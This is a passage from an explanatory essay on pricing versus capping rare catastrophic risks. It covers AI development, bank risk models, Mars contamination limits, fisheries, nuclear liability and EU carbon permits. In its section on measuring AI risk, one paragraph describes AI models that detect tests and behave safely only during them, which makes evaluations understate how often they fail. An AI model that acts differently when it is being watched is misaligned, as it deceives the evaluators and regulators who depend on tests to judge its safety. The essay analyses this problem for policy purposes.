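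d > mb/(b − m).

In the example, d is 0.5 and b is 2, so a cap is strictly better if slopes below 0.4 are possible. If she knows only that the slope is positive, m is zero and any rise in marginal damage is enough to make a cap strictly better.

A second result covers cases in which she knows some of the probabilities. Let σ be the standard deviation of the total under the best tax, as far as she can give it a probability. Let ε be how many more units firms might cut on average than in the costliest case she can't rule out. When the slope could be close to zero, Hill's formula simplifies roughly to

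advantage of the cap ≥ σ²(d − b)/2 + ε²d/2.

The first term is Weitzman's comparison, which favors the tax by 0.75 when σ is 1, as in the original market. The second term favors the cap by 0.25ε², so the cap is better overall once ε exceeds about 1.7 units.

Hill thinks climate policy fits these conditions, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports a wide range of control costs but almost nothing about their slope. He asked 14 of the relevant chapter's lead authors about the slope, and five replied. One said there were no established results, but another said economists generally assume the slope is positive and increasing. Nobody has a long record of control costs for advanced AI, so a regulator might know even less about their slope.

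Hill's result comes from severe uncertainty about control costs, not about the harm, so it does not resolve the dispute over whether a project has a 1 in 1 million or a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. Applying the cautious rule to that dispute would mean using the higher estimate, which would effectively ban the project, whether through a cap or a price. Someone would also have to decide which estimates were serious enough to count, since a single extreme estimate could determine the policy.

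The theorem also assumes that damage is convex, meaning each further unit does more harm than the last. If every unit did 6 of harm, firms that shut down under a tax of 6 would prevent harm equal to the value they lost, and the cap's advantage would disappear. The 100 independent projects in the earlier example fall outside the theorem because each further project adds slightly less expected harm.

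Many people would also reject the decision rule. A regulator who gave the shutdown case less than about a 2% chance, and otherwise expected the ordinary cost surprises of the original market, would minimise the average cost by choosing the tax of 6 over the cap of 12. Hill tested less cautious rules and found that permits still tend to be better when the regulator is averse enough to uncertainty. Without that aversion, neither instrument is consistently better.

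Hill released the study as a working paper in 2024, and its entry in the EconPapers catalogue, last updated in March 2025, lists no journal version. Economists have had far less time to test its result than Weitzman's.

### Agreeing on a target first

A government can avoid calculating the harm by choosing a target and then finding the price that meets it. Hepburn (2006), in *Regulating by prices, quantities or both*, treats the choice of instrument as a step that follows agreement on objectives and targets. In the original market, the regulator needs only the firms' expected cost curves to derive the tax of 6 from a target of 12 units.

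Deriving the price from a target makes mistakes easier to correct. If firms produce 13 units, exceeding the target, the regulator can see that the tax is too low and raise it. She gets no such signal if she misjudges the chance of a rare catastrophe, because years without a disaster are likely whether the true chance is at her low or high estimate. A target also lets voters support the same policy for different reasons, since one may think a disaster likely but moderate and another may think it unlikely but terrible.

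People can agree on a fee for different reasons, however. Suppose one expert thinks a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of $1,000 trillion. Another thinks it has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a loss of $100,000 trillion. Both calculate an expected loss of $100 billion, so they would support the same fee. With a risk budget of 1 in 1,000, the first expert would allow ten such projects and the second would allow 1,000.

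A target stated as a probability is therefore of little use unless people also agree on how much risk each project creates. If the budget for AI were 1 in 1,000, for example, more than half of the researchers in the December 2024 survey would consider it already far exceeded, since they put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, at least a hundred times the budget. A target stated in projects or computing power would be easier to enforce, but only because someone had already converted the disputed risk into a number of projects or an amount of computing power.

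The main objection to choosing a target first is that it hides a judgment about what a catastrophe would cost. Suppose a government issues permits for a fixed number of projects, and the permits trade at $50 billion each. Refusing to issue one more means giving up a project worth about $50 billion. If that project has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing the catastrophe, the catastrophe would have to cost at least $50,000 trillion for the refusal to make sense. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, a loss of $500 trillion is enough.

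The government can keep its target while both sides calculate these implied values. If it officially values the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, the target is too strict given the first probability and too loose given the second. Both sides could use the permit price to do this calculation, even if neither changed its estimate of the danger.

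## Can a risk be capped or priced if it cannot be measured?

When two experts disagree about a project's risk, one putting it at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in a million, experience could in principle show who is closer. With rare disasters, this takes far too long. Suppose a type of laboratory has a constant hazard of h per year. The chance of n years without an accident is then e^(−hn), which falls to 5% when hn equals ln 20, or almost exactly 3. After n accident-free years, a regulator can therefore rule out (with 95% confidence) only yearly hazards above about

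3/n.

Confirming that a laboratory's accident risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year requires about 30,000 accident-free laboratory-years. Three hundred laboratories could accumulate that many in a century, but only if they all did comparable work with comparable care throughout.

A shorter record can still rule out the highest estimates. Three hundred accident-free years are enough to reject a risk of 1 in 100 a year, but they are almost no help in choosing between low estimates. If the regulator starts by giving equal weight to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, she should still give the higher estimate 49.8% of the weight after 100 accident-free years, because a clean record was very likely under either estimate.

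Near misses are more frequent than catastrophes, so a risk can be estimated from them sooner. If one leak in ten starts an epidemic, confirming that epidemics happen less than once in 10,000 years only requires confirming that leaks happen less than once in 1,000 years. That takes 3,000 years without a leak instead of 30,000 years without an epidemic. But someone has to justify the one-in-ten figure, and laboratories will have a reason to hide leaks if each one raises their bill.

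### What a firm gains by understating its risk

A tax and a tradable cap both depend on counting each firm's units of risk, so a firm saves the same amount by underreporting under either if the tax equals the permit price. If a firm creates 10 units but reports 5, it saves 30 under a tax of 6 per unit. It also saves 30 if permits cost 6 each, because it needs five fewer.

The two instruments differ in how one firm's understatement affects the others. In the earlier market, firms A and B each start with 10 units, and either a cap of 12 or a tax of 6 leaves 12 units in all. If they report only half of what they create, more risk remains:

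| What the firms report | Units left under a cap of 12 | Units left under a tax of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both report everything | 12 | 12 |
| B reports half its units | 16.8 | 13 |
| Both report half their units | 20 | 16 |

When B understates its risk under the tax, A still cuts 6 units. Under the cap, B needs fewer permits, so the permit price falls from 6 to 2.8 and A cuts only 2.8 units. If both firms report half their risk, they need at most 10 permits between them, so the cap of 12 has no effect.

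A regulator who knew that both firms reported half could correct for it by issuing 6 permits or setting a tax of 12. Either would bring the true total back to 12, but would also raise the price of each reported unit from 6 to 12, which doubles the reward for hiding another one.

Honest mistakes in firms' risk estimates distort the total less than deliberate understatement does. Suppose 100 firms each create one unit of risk, and each firm's estimate is equally likely to be 50% too high or 50% too low. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the estimated total is typically off by only about 5%. But if every firm understates its risk by 20%, the estimated total is 20% too low however many firms there are.

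Firms can also understate their risk by choosing among honest estimates. If a firm commissions five independent estimates, each equally likely to be too high or too low, and submits the lowest, it will understate its risk 31 times out of 32.

### What German banks did with their own risk models

Regulators have tried letting banks measure their own risk. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Banks prefer to use less capital, so a rule that requires more of it for riskier loans works like a charge on risk. Older rules set one requirement for each broad category of loan, which encouraged banks to pick the riskiest loans in a category because those paid more interest. In 2007, Germany implemented Basel II, an international agreement that let banks calculate the requirement with their own models if a supervisor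 approved them.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, including 45 large ones that chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. Meanwhile, a company might have one loan under the new rules and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks reported the probability that the company would default within a year, but that estimate affected the capital requirement only at the first bank.

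For the same company in the same year, banks reported a probability 22% to 29% lower when it affected their capital. For a typical loan, this reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The averages for all loans by the 45 banks point the same way:

| | Reported risk affects capital | Reported risk does not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
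| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Where reported risk affected capital, actual defaults exceeded the banks' estimates in every year from 2008 to 2012. The recession does not explain this gap, because the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The higher interest rates suggest that the banks knew which loans were risky. They also understated risk most when they had the most to gain from it, for example when they were short of capital. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

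The 45 banks also increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the old approach. A market for risk permits could have the same effect, because firms that are good at lowering their measured risk could afford to expand.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. But by 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low, and the shortfall was about 0.8 percentage points larger than for loans made in the year before. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

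Supervision did not prevent the bias, even though banks had to show that they had used each model for at least three years and check it against actual defaults every year. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at identifying which borrowers would default. A model can therefore rank risks well while understating nearly all of them, so a regulator might be able to trust a firm's ranking of its experiments without trusting its estimate of their total risk.

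The researchers could detect the bias because companies default often. Banks had about 51,000 loans under the new rules in 2008, and more than 1,000 of them defaulted within a year. Showing that estimates are 25% too low takes roughly 50 defaults, since with fewer the gap could easily be chance. To detect an error of that size in estimates of laboratory pandemic risk, a regulator would have to wait for about 50 pandemics.

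Behn and colleagues think their evidence supports simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. For dangerous research, the regulator could set a fixed risk weight for each type of experiment instead of letting laboratories estimate their own. This would bring back the problem of firms choosing the riskiest activity within each category, though narrow categories would reduce it. Fixed weights seem the better choice when nobody can check a firm's own estimate against experience.

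### When inspectors check only some firms

Cheating also changes Weitzman's comparison between a price and a cap. Montero (2002), in *Prices versus quantities with incomplete enforcement*, found that the two still do equally well when the regulator knows costs and benefits exactly, but that when the regulator is uncertain about them, a cap compares better with a price than it would under full enforcement.

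In his model, firms report whether they have complied, and inspectors visit a random share of them. They fine each violator they find and make it comply in the next period. Inspections cost too much for full compliance to be worthwhile. Let γ be the share of would-be violators that are complying at any given time. With the slopes b and d and the variance s² as before, the formula in *Markets for environmental protection* (Montero, 2004) gives the price an advantage over the cap of

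γs²(b − (2 − γ)d)/(2b²).

With full compliance, γ is 1 and this is Weitzman's formula. With less compliance, the slope of marginal damage, d, is multiplied by a number greater than 1. If the two slopes are equal, a cap and a price do equally well under Weitzman's formula, but the cap does better when compliance is incomplete.

The reason is that cheating makes the cap more flexible. A strictly enforced cap holds the total fixed even when cuts turn out to be very expensive. If some firms can avoid detection, more of them cheat when cuts are expensive, so the total rises somewhat. That adjustment had been the price's main advantage over the cap.

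However, the multiplier on d is always less than 2, so incomplete enforcement can reverse the ranking only if d is between half of b and b. Suppose b is 2, d is 1.2 and s² is 4. With full compliance, the price is better by 0.4. If γ is 0.2, the cap is better by only 0.016. In the earlier example of steep marginal damage, where d is 6, the cap's advantage falls from 2 to 0.88. Weak enforcement makes both instruments less effective, so the choice between them often matters less.

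Montero assumes that the regulator expects a certain amount of cheating and sets the cap or tax to allow for it, so his result does not contradict the market of A and B, where understatement hurt the cap more than the tax. If the regulator does not know how much firms cheat, the cap can still fail badly.

Stranlund, Chavez and Villena (2009) question whether a regulator should tolerate cheating, arguing that the best emissions tax usually comes with enough enforcement to make every firm comply. They allow an exception where the regulator can observe something that helps her predict which firms are cheating. The comparison between caps and taxes also changes if one is easier to enforce. *Prices vs. Quantities with incomplete enforcement and different enforcement probabilities* finds that when agreements between countries enforce caps more strictly than taxes, comparing slopes alone can lead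 to the wrong choice.

Montero assumes that inspectors can measure a firm's emissions accurately once they arrive, but no inspection can reveal a laboratory's chance of starting a pandemic. Inspectors can count experiments or check air filters, so his result applies more naturally to a cap on a proxy, a measurable quantity that the government regulates in place of the risk.

Santiago, Chile, has run a permit market for about 600 sources of airborne particles, such as industrial plants. The regulator cannot record their actual emissions, so it uses the most each source could emit as a proxy. Inspectors check each source's size and fuel once a year, and its owner needs permits for that maximum. A source that runs all day therefore needs as many permits as an identical one that runs for an hour.

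Trading can then increase pollution without breaking the cap. Suppose a laboratory that uses 80% of its capacity buys permits for 10 experiments from one that uses 20%. The permitted total stays the same, but the two laboratories together now carry out six more experiments. Montero shows that a permit market of this kind can lead to more pollution than a uniform standard. The outcome depends on whether the firms that produce most also clean up least, and on whether cleaner equipment leads firms to produce more.

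### Charging everyone for the shared outcome

Sometimes a regulator can measure the total harm but not how much each polluter caused, as when fertiliser from many farms runs into one river. *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson, 1988) proposed charging each polluter according to the total pollution in the environment.

Suppose the regulator can see only how many units A and B create together. She charges each of them 6 for every unit the total is above 12, and pays each of them 6 for every unit it is below 12, so she never has to find out who created which unit. If either cuts one more unit, its bill falls by 6, just as it would under an ordinary tax. A therefore cuts 6 units and B cuts 2, which brings the total to 12, and neither pays anything.

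This works only if A and B act separately. If they cooperate, each unit they cut reduces their combined bills by 12 instead of 6. A then cuts all 10 of its units and B cuts 4, leaving 6 units in all, which is too few. *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) found the same pattern in the laboratory. Participants who could not communicate produced close to the best total, while those who could produced much less.

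A lower charge corrects this if the regulator knows that the firms are cooperating. In the example, a charge of 3 would bring the total back to 12. Millock and Salanié, in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, show that collective charges are much less useful if the regulator does not know whether firms are cooperating. They recommend a low collective charge for groups that cooperate and individual taxes for those that do not, if the regulator can pay to monitor individual firms.

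A regulator can take new measurements of a river every season, but if a catastrophe can happen at most once, she has nothing to charge for until it is too late. She could announce that every developer will pay the full cost of a disaster, whoever causes it. But the developers are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay for the harm they might cause. A developer that owns $1 billion would bear only a ten-thousandth of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster, so the threat gives it only a ten-thousandth of the right incentive. If the disaster kills everyone, nobody will be left to collect any payment.

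A collective fine would also bankrupt developers that had been careful. The regulator could instead charge for near misses, which happen more often and cost less than catastrophes. But every developer would then save money if a near miss stayed secret, so developers would have a reason to hide one another's near misses.

### How well can anyone measure the risk from AI?

For AI, 30,000 trials need not take 30,000 years, because a developer can test many copies of a system at once. This helps with failures that a test can reproduce, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. But the chance of a catastrophe also depends on who uses the system, what it can control and how people respond, which tests cover much less well.

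Banerjee and Raju divide an AI system's risk among its data, hardware and models, and propose estimating it from the system's behaviour in use. Their method predicts what the system will do, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimates of which component is responsible for any surprises. It never observes the risk directly. If a system behaved as predicted right up to a disaster, there would be no surprises to learn from, so the estimate would depend heavily on the ratings that people initially gave the system's components. Banerjee and Raju prove that their method can keep a system within a risk budget, but only under stated assumptions.

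Two well-known guides to managing AI risk, from the US standards agency NIST and the International Organization for Standardization, do not calculate risk from a system's behaviour. One recent statistical method can detect when harm has become more frequent by calculating a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is useful for raising an alarm, but a regulator needs an upper bound to certify that a system is safe enough for a given risk budget. If no harm occurs in n independent trials, the upper bound is still about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that a risk is very small requires a very large number of trials.

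Another approach is to divide a possible disaster into steps and ask experts how likely each one is. For an attack with an engineered virus, the steps might include someone attempting it, getting useful help from AI, making the virus, releasing it and starting an epidemic. If each of these five steps has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is 1 in 100,000. But if every estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 24 million to 1 in 400. The errors would partly cancel if they were independent, but experts who misjudge what AI can do are likely to be wrong about several steps in the same direction.

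Such models are still more useful than asking for a single probability of doom, because they show which steps experts disagree about, and researchers can test some of those steps. They can help a government decide which safeguards to require, but they are not yet precise enough to set a tax, which would vary by a factor of about 60,000 across the range in the example.

AI developers publish their own risk reports, but these often describe a danger with a word such as "low" instead of a probability. One reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and the fee on the first reading would be a thousand times the fee on the second. If a government asked for a number, the developer would have the same reason as the German banks to choose a small one. An insurer that had to pay for part of the loss would have more reason to estimate the risk carefully, although *When Does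 Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win customers.

Tests can also underestimate the risk when the developer is honest, because some AI models can detect when they are being tested. Suppose a model would cause a serious failure once in 1,000 uses, but it detects 90% of tests and behaves safely in them. Testers would then see only about one failure in 10,000 trials. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. If the model passed 30,000 tests but detected 27,000 of them, only the other 3,000 would be evidence about ordinary use. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000, but testers who didn't know which tests the model had detected would calculate it as 1 in 10,000.

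## What happened when societies rationed or priced rare disasters?

In the 1960s, space agencies tried to ration a probability. They agreed on the highest acceptable chance that spacecraft would carry life from Earth to Mars, then divided that chance among countries and missions. For other dangers, governments have mostly regulated quantities that are easier to measure, such as tonnes of fish, tonnes of carbon dioxide, or the money a nuclear operator owes after an accident.

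### Rationing the chance of contaminating Mars

A microbe from Earth that survived on Mars could ruin the search for life there, because scientists might never again be able to tell native organisms from imported ones. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967), in *Contamination of Mars*, pointed out that a single microbe reproducing once a month, with nothing else to limit its growth, would take less than ten years to fill Martian soil as densely as microbes fill Earth's.

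In 1959, NASA ordered that any spacecraft that might hit another world be sterile. According to *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), NASA's history of these efforts, staff soon found that they could not kill every microbe without wrecking the equipment, so they had to decide how much risk to accept.

The international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) recommended the first limits in 1964, after a study group met in Florence. A spacecraft meant to land could have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a living microbe. An unsterilised craft flying past or orbiting could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident. The Soviet member of the group was ill and missed the discussion. Sagan, who was also a member, and his colleagues write that those present each gave their best guess for every factor in the calculation, then talked until they agreed on a result.

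COSPAR soon added a risk budget for the planet as a whole. All missions together could have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating it during the period of biological exploration, meaning the years scientists expected to need to look for life there. COSPAR then divided the budget by country:

| | Allowed chance of contaminating the planet |
|---|---|
| United States | 4.4 in 10,000 |
| Soviet Union | 4.4 in 10,000 |
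| All other countries together | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| Total | 10 in 10,000 |

At this size, adding probabilities overstates the total by only about 0.03%, so nobody needed to convert them to hazards.

A NASA official divided the US share among missions according to each mission's type and how many similar ones NASA expected to fly. He first gave 7.2 in 100,000 to each of the two Viking missions, which were to land on Mars in 1976. After several Mariner missions to Mars succeeded, he raised the pair's combined allowance from 14.4 to 20 in 100,000. *Planetary Quarantine*, a chapter Hall wrote from inside the NASA programme, says the method generally favoured orbiters and flybys over landers. Orbiters and flybys could often meet their limits with reliable guidance alone, while landers needed expensive decontamination.

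The allowance could therefore move from one American mission to another, but an official made the transfers. NASA's account of the scheme mentions no sales between countries.

Each space agency also judged its own compliance. Hall explains that NASA staff sampled the spacecraft's surfaces to count the microbes there, and estimated how many were sealed inside. They multiplied the total by the chance that a microbe would survive the journey and entry into the atmosphere, escape from the craft alive and then grow on Mars. The result had to be below the mission's limit.

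The Soviet Union gave few details about how it sterilised its spacecraft, and some American scientists concluded that strict limits on US missions made little sense. *Planetary Contamination II* (1967) argued that no American precaution could bring the chance of contamination below the level that Soviet missions had already created. It proposed setting the US contribution at some fraction of the Soviet one, and letting US engineers use cheaper sterilisation methods if the Soviet Union would not disclose its own.

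The argument that American care was pointless holds only if Soviet spacecraft had almost certainly contaminated the planet. If there was a 10% chance that they had, American precautions kept 90% of their value. The argument is stronger as an objection to cost, since the US was paying a lot to remove a small risk while a larger one may have remained. In principle, tradable allowances could have helped by letting the US pay the Soviet Union to sterilise its spacecraft more thoroughly, but the US had no way to check that the risk had fallen.

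### The number nobody could estimate

Engineers could test most of the factors in NASA's calculation. For example, they fired pellets of spacecraft material at high speed to see how many of the microbes inside survived. But they knew too little about Mars to test whether a microbe would grow there.

In 1970, a US advisory committee put the chance of Earth microbes growing on Mars at 3 in a billion, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true value was above 1 in 10,000. NASA cautiously chose 1 in a million for Viking, which meant sterilising each lander with heat. Viking then found strong oxidants in the soil and no detectable organic compounds, both of which made growth less likely. The committee that reviewed the results in 1978 thought the chance of growth near the surface was "extremely low", but knew of no quantitative basis for giving a number. The National Academies' *Excerpts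 from the 1978 Report* show that it "reluctantly" recommended one anyway, because COSPAR's limit could not be applied without it. The committee multiplied six guesses, including 1 in 100 for enough liquid water and 1 in 10 for surviving repeated freezing and thawing, and got 1 in 10 billion.

The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) reports that estimates of the chance of growth varied by ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. Even the narrower range of values from the 1970s makes an enormous difference to what the budget allows. In 1992, another committee worked through an example, described in the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, in which each microbe on a spacecraft has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the Martian surface alive. Here is how many microbes the spacecraft could carry if it used the whole budget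 of 1 in 1,000:

| Assumed chance that a microbe grows on Mars | Microbes allowed on the spacecraft |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the 1970 committee's extreme case) | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million (NASA's choice for Viking) | 10 million |
| 3 in 1 billion (the 1970 committee's best estimate) | 3.3 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion (the 1978 committee, near the surface) | 100 billion |

The 1992 committee calculated only the last row, to show that the method was useless. A spacecraft could carry 100,000 microbes on every square centimetre and still meet the limit. The budget of 1 in 1,000 had stayed the same since the 1960s, but engineers could not use it to work out how clean a spacecraft had to be.

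By then COSPAR had already changed its approach. In 1984 it accepted a NASA proposal to sort missions into five categories, by destination and by whether they would fly past, orbit, land or return to Earth. Each category has its own precautions. The 1992 committee welcomed the change. It thought microbes from Earth had almost no chance of multiplying on Mars, but it still wanted clean landers, because even dead microbes could produce a false result in an instrument looking for life.

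The current rules for Mars count bacterial spores, which are hardy and easy to grow in a laboratory. Under COSPAR's policy (2026), an ordinary lander may carry an average of 300 spores per square metre and 300,000 on its surfaces in all. A lander that searches for living organisms may carry only 30, or must sterilise the parts that handle samples to the same standard. Spores are an imperfect proxy. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* notes that growing microbes in a laboratory can miss as many as 99% of those present. But two inspectors who swab the same panel should get similar counts, whereas no one could expect similar agreement on the chance of growth.

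COSPAR still uses a probability limit of 1 in 1,000 as a general guideline, and its 2026 policy adds a test for icy worlds such as the moons of Jupiter and Saturn. A mission can avoid the stricter categories by showing that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of it will reach somewhere warmer than −28 °C within 1,000 years. No known organism from Earth can multiply below that temperature. For Jupiter's moon Ganymede, scientists calculated that material would take at least 7,000 years to sink far enough through the ice. Because this argument is based on physics, no one has to guess whether a microbe would grow. COSPAR expects that this will be very difficult to show for Europa and Enceladus, where water may lie close to the surface.

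The whole policy is voluntary, as COSPAR itself states, so any penalty has to come from the government that authorises the mission.

### Fishing for shares

A fish stock can also collapse suddenly, but a fishing boat's catch is much easier to measure than the boat's chance of causing a collapse. Under catch shares, the government sets a total catch for the season and gives each fisher a fixed percentage. Scientists advise on the total, which can rise or fall every year. A fisher with 1% may land 400 tonnes when the total is 40,000 tonnes and 200 tonnes when it is 20,000. In the most common version, called individual transferable quotas, fishers can sell their shares.

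When a fishery has an overall catch limit but no individual shares, fishers have an incentive to catch fish before their rivals do. Individual shares remove that incentive. They also give fishers a stake in the future of the stock, because a share is worth more when there are more fish.

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. Nearly a third of the fisheries without catch shares had collapsed, compared with about half that proportion of those with them, according to TerraDaily's *New Study Offers Solution To Global Fisheries Collapse*. The true effect may be larger, because some fisheries had already collapsed when they adopted catch shares.

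But the comparison included only 121 fisheries with transferable quotas or something close to them (BBC 2008). Governments did not choose those 121 at random, and a country able to run a quota market may be better at managing fish in other ways. The study included corrections for such differences, but it could not measure everything that makes a fishery well run.

It also counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of the highest catch on record. Catches can fall that far because regulators tighten the rules or demand drops, even if fish are plentiful. Later work has looked at fish stocks more directly. In a 2010 study of North American fisheries, the ecologist Timothy Essington found that catch shares made catches and fishing rates steadier from year to year but did little to change the average size of stocks.

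Catch shares usually come with a firm limit on the total catch. Much of the benefit may come from the limit, which a government could enforce without allowing trading. The 2008 study is therefore good evidence for combining catch shares with a limit, but weak evidence for trading itself.

### Why a fee might protect fish better

A catch limit protects a fish stock only if the government knows roughly how many fish there are. Weitzman argued in 2002 that when the main uncertainty is about the size of the stock, a fee on each tonne landed works better than a quota.

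Suppose a government wants to leave 60,000 tonnes of fish in the sea at the end of the season. The stock is equally likely to start at 80,000 or 120,000 tonnes, and the government must choose its policy before it knows which. A quota of 40,000 tonnes leaves 60,000 tonnes on average, but the actual amount left will be either 40,000 or 80,000.

Suppose that fish sell for €2,000 a tonne and become more expensive to catch as they get scarcer. When x thousand tonnes are left, catching the next tonne costs €60,000/x. A landing fee of €1,000 a tonne leaves boats with €1,000 for each tonne they sell, so they stop when 60,000 tonnes remain and the cost of catching another tonne reaches that amount. This holds whatever the stock was at the start. The government doesn't have to find out how many fish there are, because the boats do so by fishing.

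The fee loses this advantage if the surprise is in the price of fish:

| Starting stock and price of fish | Left under a quota of 40,000 tonnes | Left under a fee of €1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 tonnes, €2,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 120,000 tonnes, €2,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| 80,000 tonnes, €2,500 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 120,000 tonnes, €2,500 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

If the stock collapses whenever fewer than 50,000 tonnes remain, the quota causes a collapse when the stock starts low, and the fee causes one when the price of fish is high. The quota is safer if the government knows more about the size of the stock than about the fish market, and the fee is safer if the reverse is true.

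Weitzman's result fits the earlier formula for correlated uncertainty. When the fish stock is low, another tonne costs more to catch, so fishers gain less from it, but catching it does more harm. The correlation φ is therefore negative, unlike in Stavins's ozone example, and this favours a price.

The argument for landing fees fails for fish that gather in dense schools, because boats can catch the last of them almost as cheaply as the first. Off Newfoundland, catch rates for cod stayed high until shortly before the stock collapsed in the early 1990s, so a fee would have given crews little reason to stop in time. Most dangerous technologies probably pose the same problem, because a laboratory's next experiment does not become more expensive as an accident gets closer.

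Governments can also reduce the quota's disadvantage by surveying the stock before each season, which is why catch shares are percentages of a total that can change. Landing fees are rare, probably in part because free shares let the people already fishing keep the value of the fish, while a fee takes some of it.

### Making nuclear operators pay

Nuclear power has never had a market in permits for accident risk. Regulators tell operators how to build and run reactors, and liability law adds something like a price, which an operator pays only after an accident.

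In the US, this system began with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers would then cover a reactor for only $60 million, while a government study published that year estimated that a severe accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Companies did not want to build reactors on those terms, so Congress promised $500 million of public money on top of the insurance and limited total liability to the combined $560 million.

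Congress later replaced most of the public money with payments from the industry. Since 2024, each site has needed $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must pay up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors taking part, the total available is roughly $15.5 billion. Operators are not liable for costs above that total, though Congress can decide to provide more.

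To see how strong the incentive is, suppose an operator skips some maintenance and adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, which falls on four groups:

| Who pays | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|
| The operator, through the industry pool | $1,580 |
| The site's insurer | $5,000 |
| Other operators, through the industry pool | $148,520 |
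| The public, as victims or taxpayers | $844,900 |

The operator pays less than 0.2% of the harm it expects to cause. The risk of losing its own reactor gives it a much stronger reason to be careful. If the reactor is worth $5 billion, that risk adds $50,000 to the operator's expected cost, more than 30 times its payment to the pool. The pool has a larger effect on the other operators, who together have almost a hundred times as much at stake in that maintenance as the operator does through the pool.

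After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect and rate each plant. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers damage to the plants themselves, requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Unplanned shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, became much rarer over the next two decades.

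It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from insurance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators had watched the owner of Three Mile Island lose a nearly new reactor. Insurers could refuse cover or charge more, which gave operators some reason to follow the inspectors' advice, but most of the inspecting was done by operators rather than insurers.

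Insurers also have too few disasters on record to set premiums from them. US reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 without another core meltdown. By the 3/n rule, this rules out a yearly risk above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor. The record is far too short to confirm that reactors meet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for severe core damage, which is 1 in 10,000. Inspectors therefore look at maintenance, training and near misses, much as planetary protection officers look at spores.

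Removing the limit on liability would not by itself make operators pay for the harm, because an operator can be judgment-proof, meaning that it owes more than it can pay. Japanese law sets no limit, but the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant had to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover. After the accident in 2011, compensation rose above ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount. The company could not pay, so the government took control of it and financed the payments through a special fund.

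### Too many permits for carbon

In the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, each permit allows the holder to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. Power stations and factories measure or calculate their emissions, independent verifiers check the figures, and a firm with too few permits pays a fine and still has to make up the shortfall. Compliance has been high, and the system's problems have come from the total number of permits.

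At first, national governments proposed how many permits their own industries should get, and gave nearly all of them away. Nobody had good figures for past emissions. The first verified results, published in the spring of 2006, showed that firms had emitted about 4% less than their permits allowed, and the permit price halved within days. Firms could not save these permits for the next period, which began in 2008, so by the end of 2007 a permit was worth almost nothing.

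For the second period, the EU set a tighter total and let firms keep unused permits. Then the recession cut industrial output, and firms bought large numbers of cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013, they held about 2 billion spare permits, enough to cover roughly a year's emissions, and the price had fallen below €5.

Firms kept their emissions below the cap despite the low price. But they had little reason to make further cuts, even cheap ones, as in the north-eastern US permit market during the same recession. With a full year's worth of spare permits, they could have doubled their emissions in one year without breaking any rule.

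The EU took years to respond. It first postponed the sale of 900 million permits. In 2019, it opened a reserve that withholds permits from auction whenever firms hold more than 833 million spare ones, and since 2023 it has cancelled most of the permits the reserve collects. The price rose as these changes approached, and it briefly passed €100 in February 2023. That year, the EU also lowered the cap, so that emissions from the sectors originally covered must be 62% below their 2005 level by 2030.

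By 2024, those emissions were about half their 2005 level, according to the European Commission. Part of that drop came from subsidies for wind and solar power, the recession and high gas prices rather than from the cap. Firms still held about 1.15 billion spare permits at the end of 2024.

### What could be traded

The cases differ in how many of the three difficult properties they had, and in what people could trade:

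| | Mars | Fisheries | Nuclear power | European carbon market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
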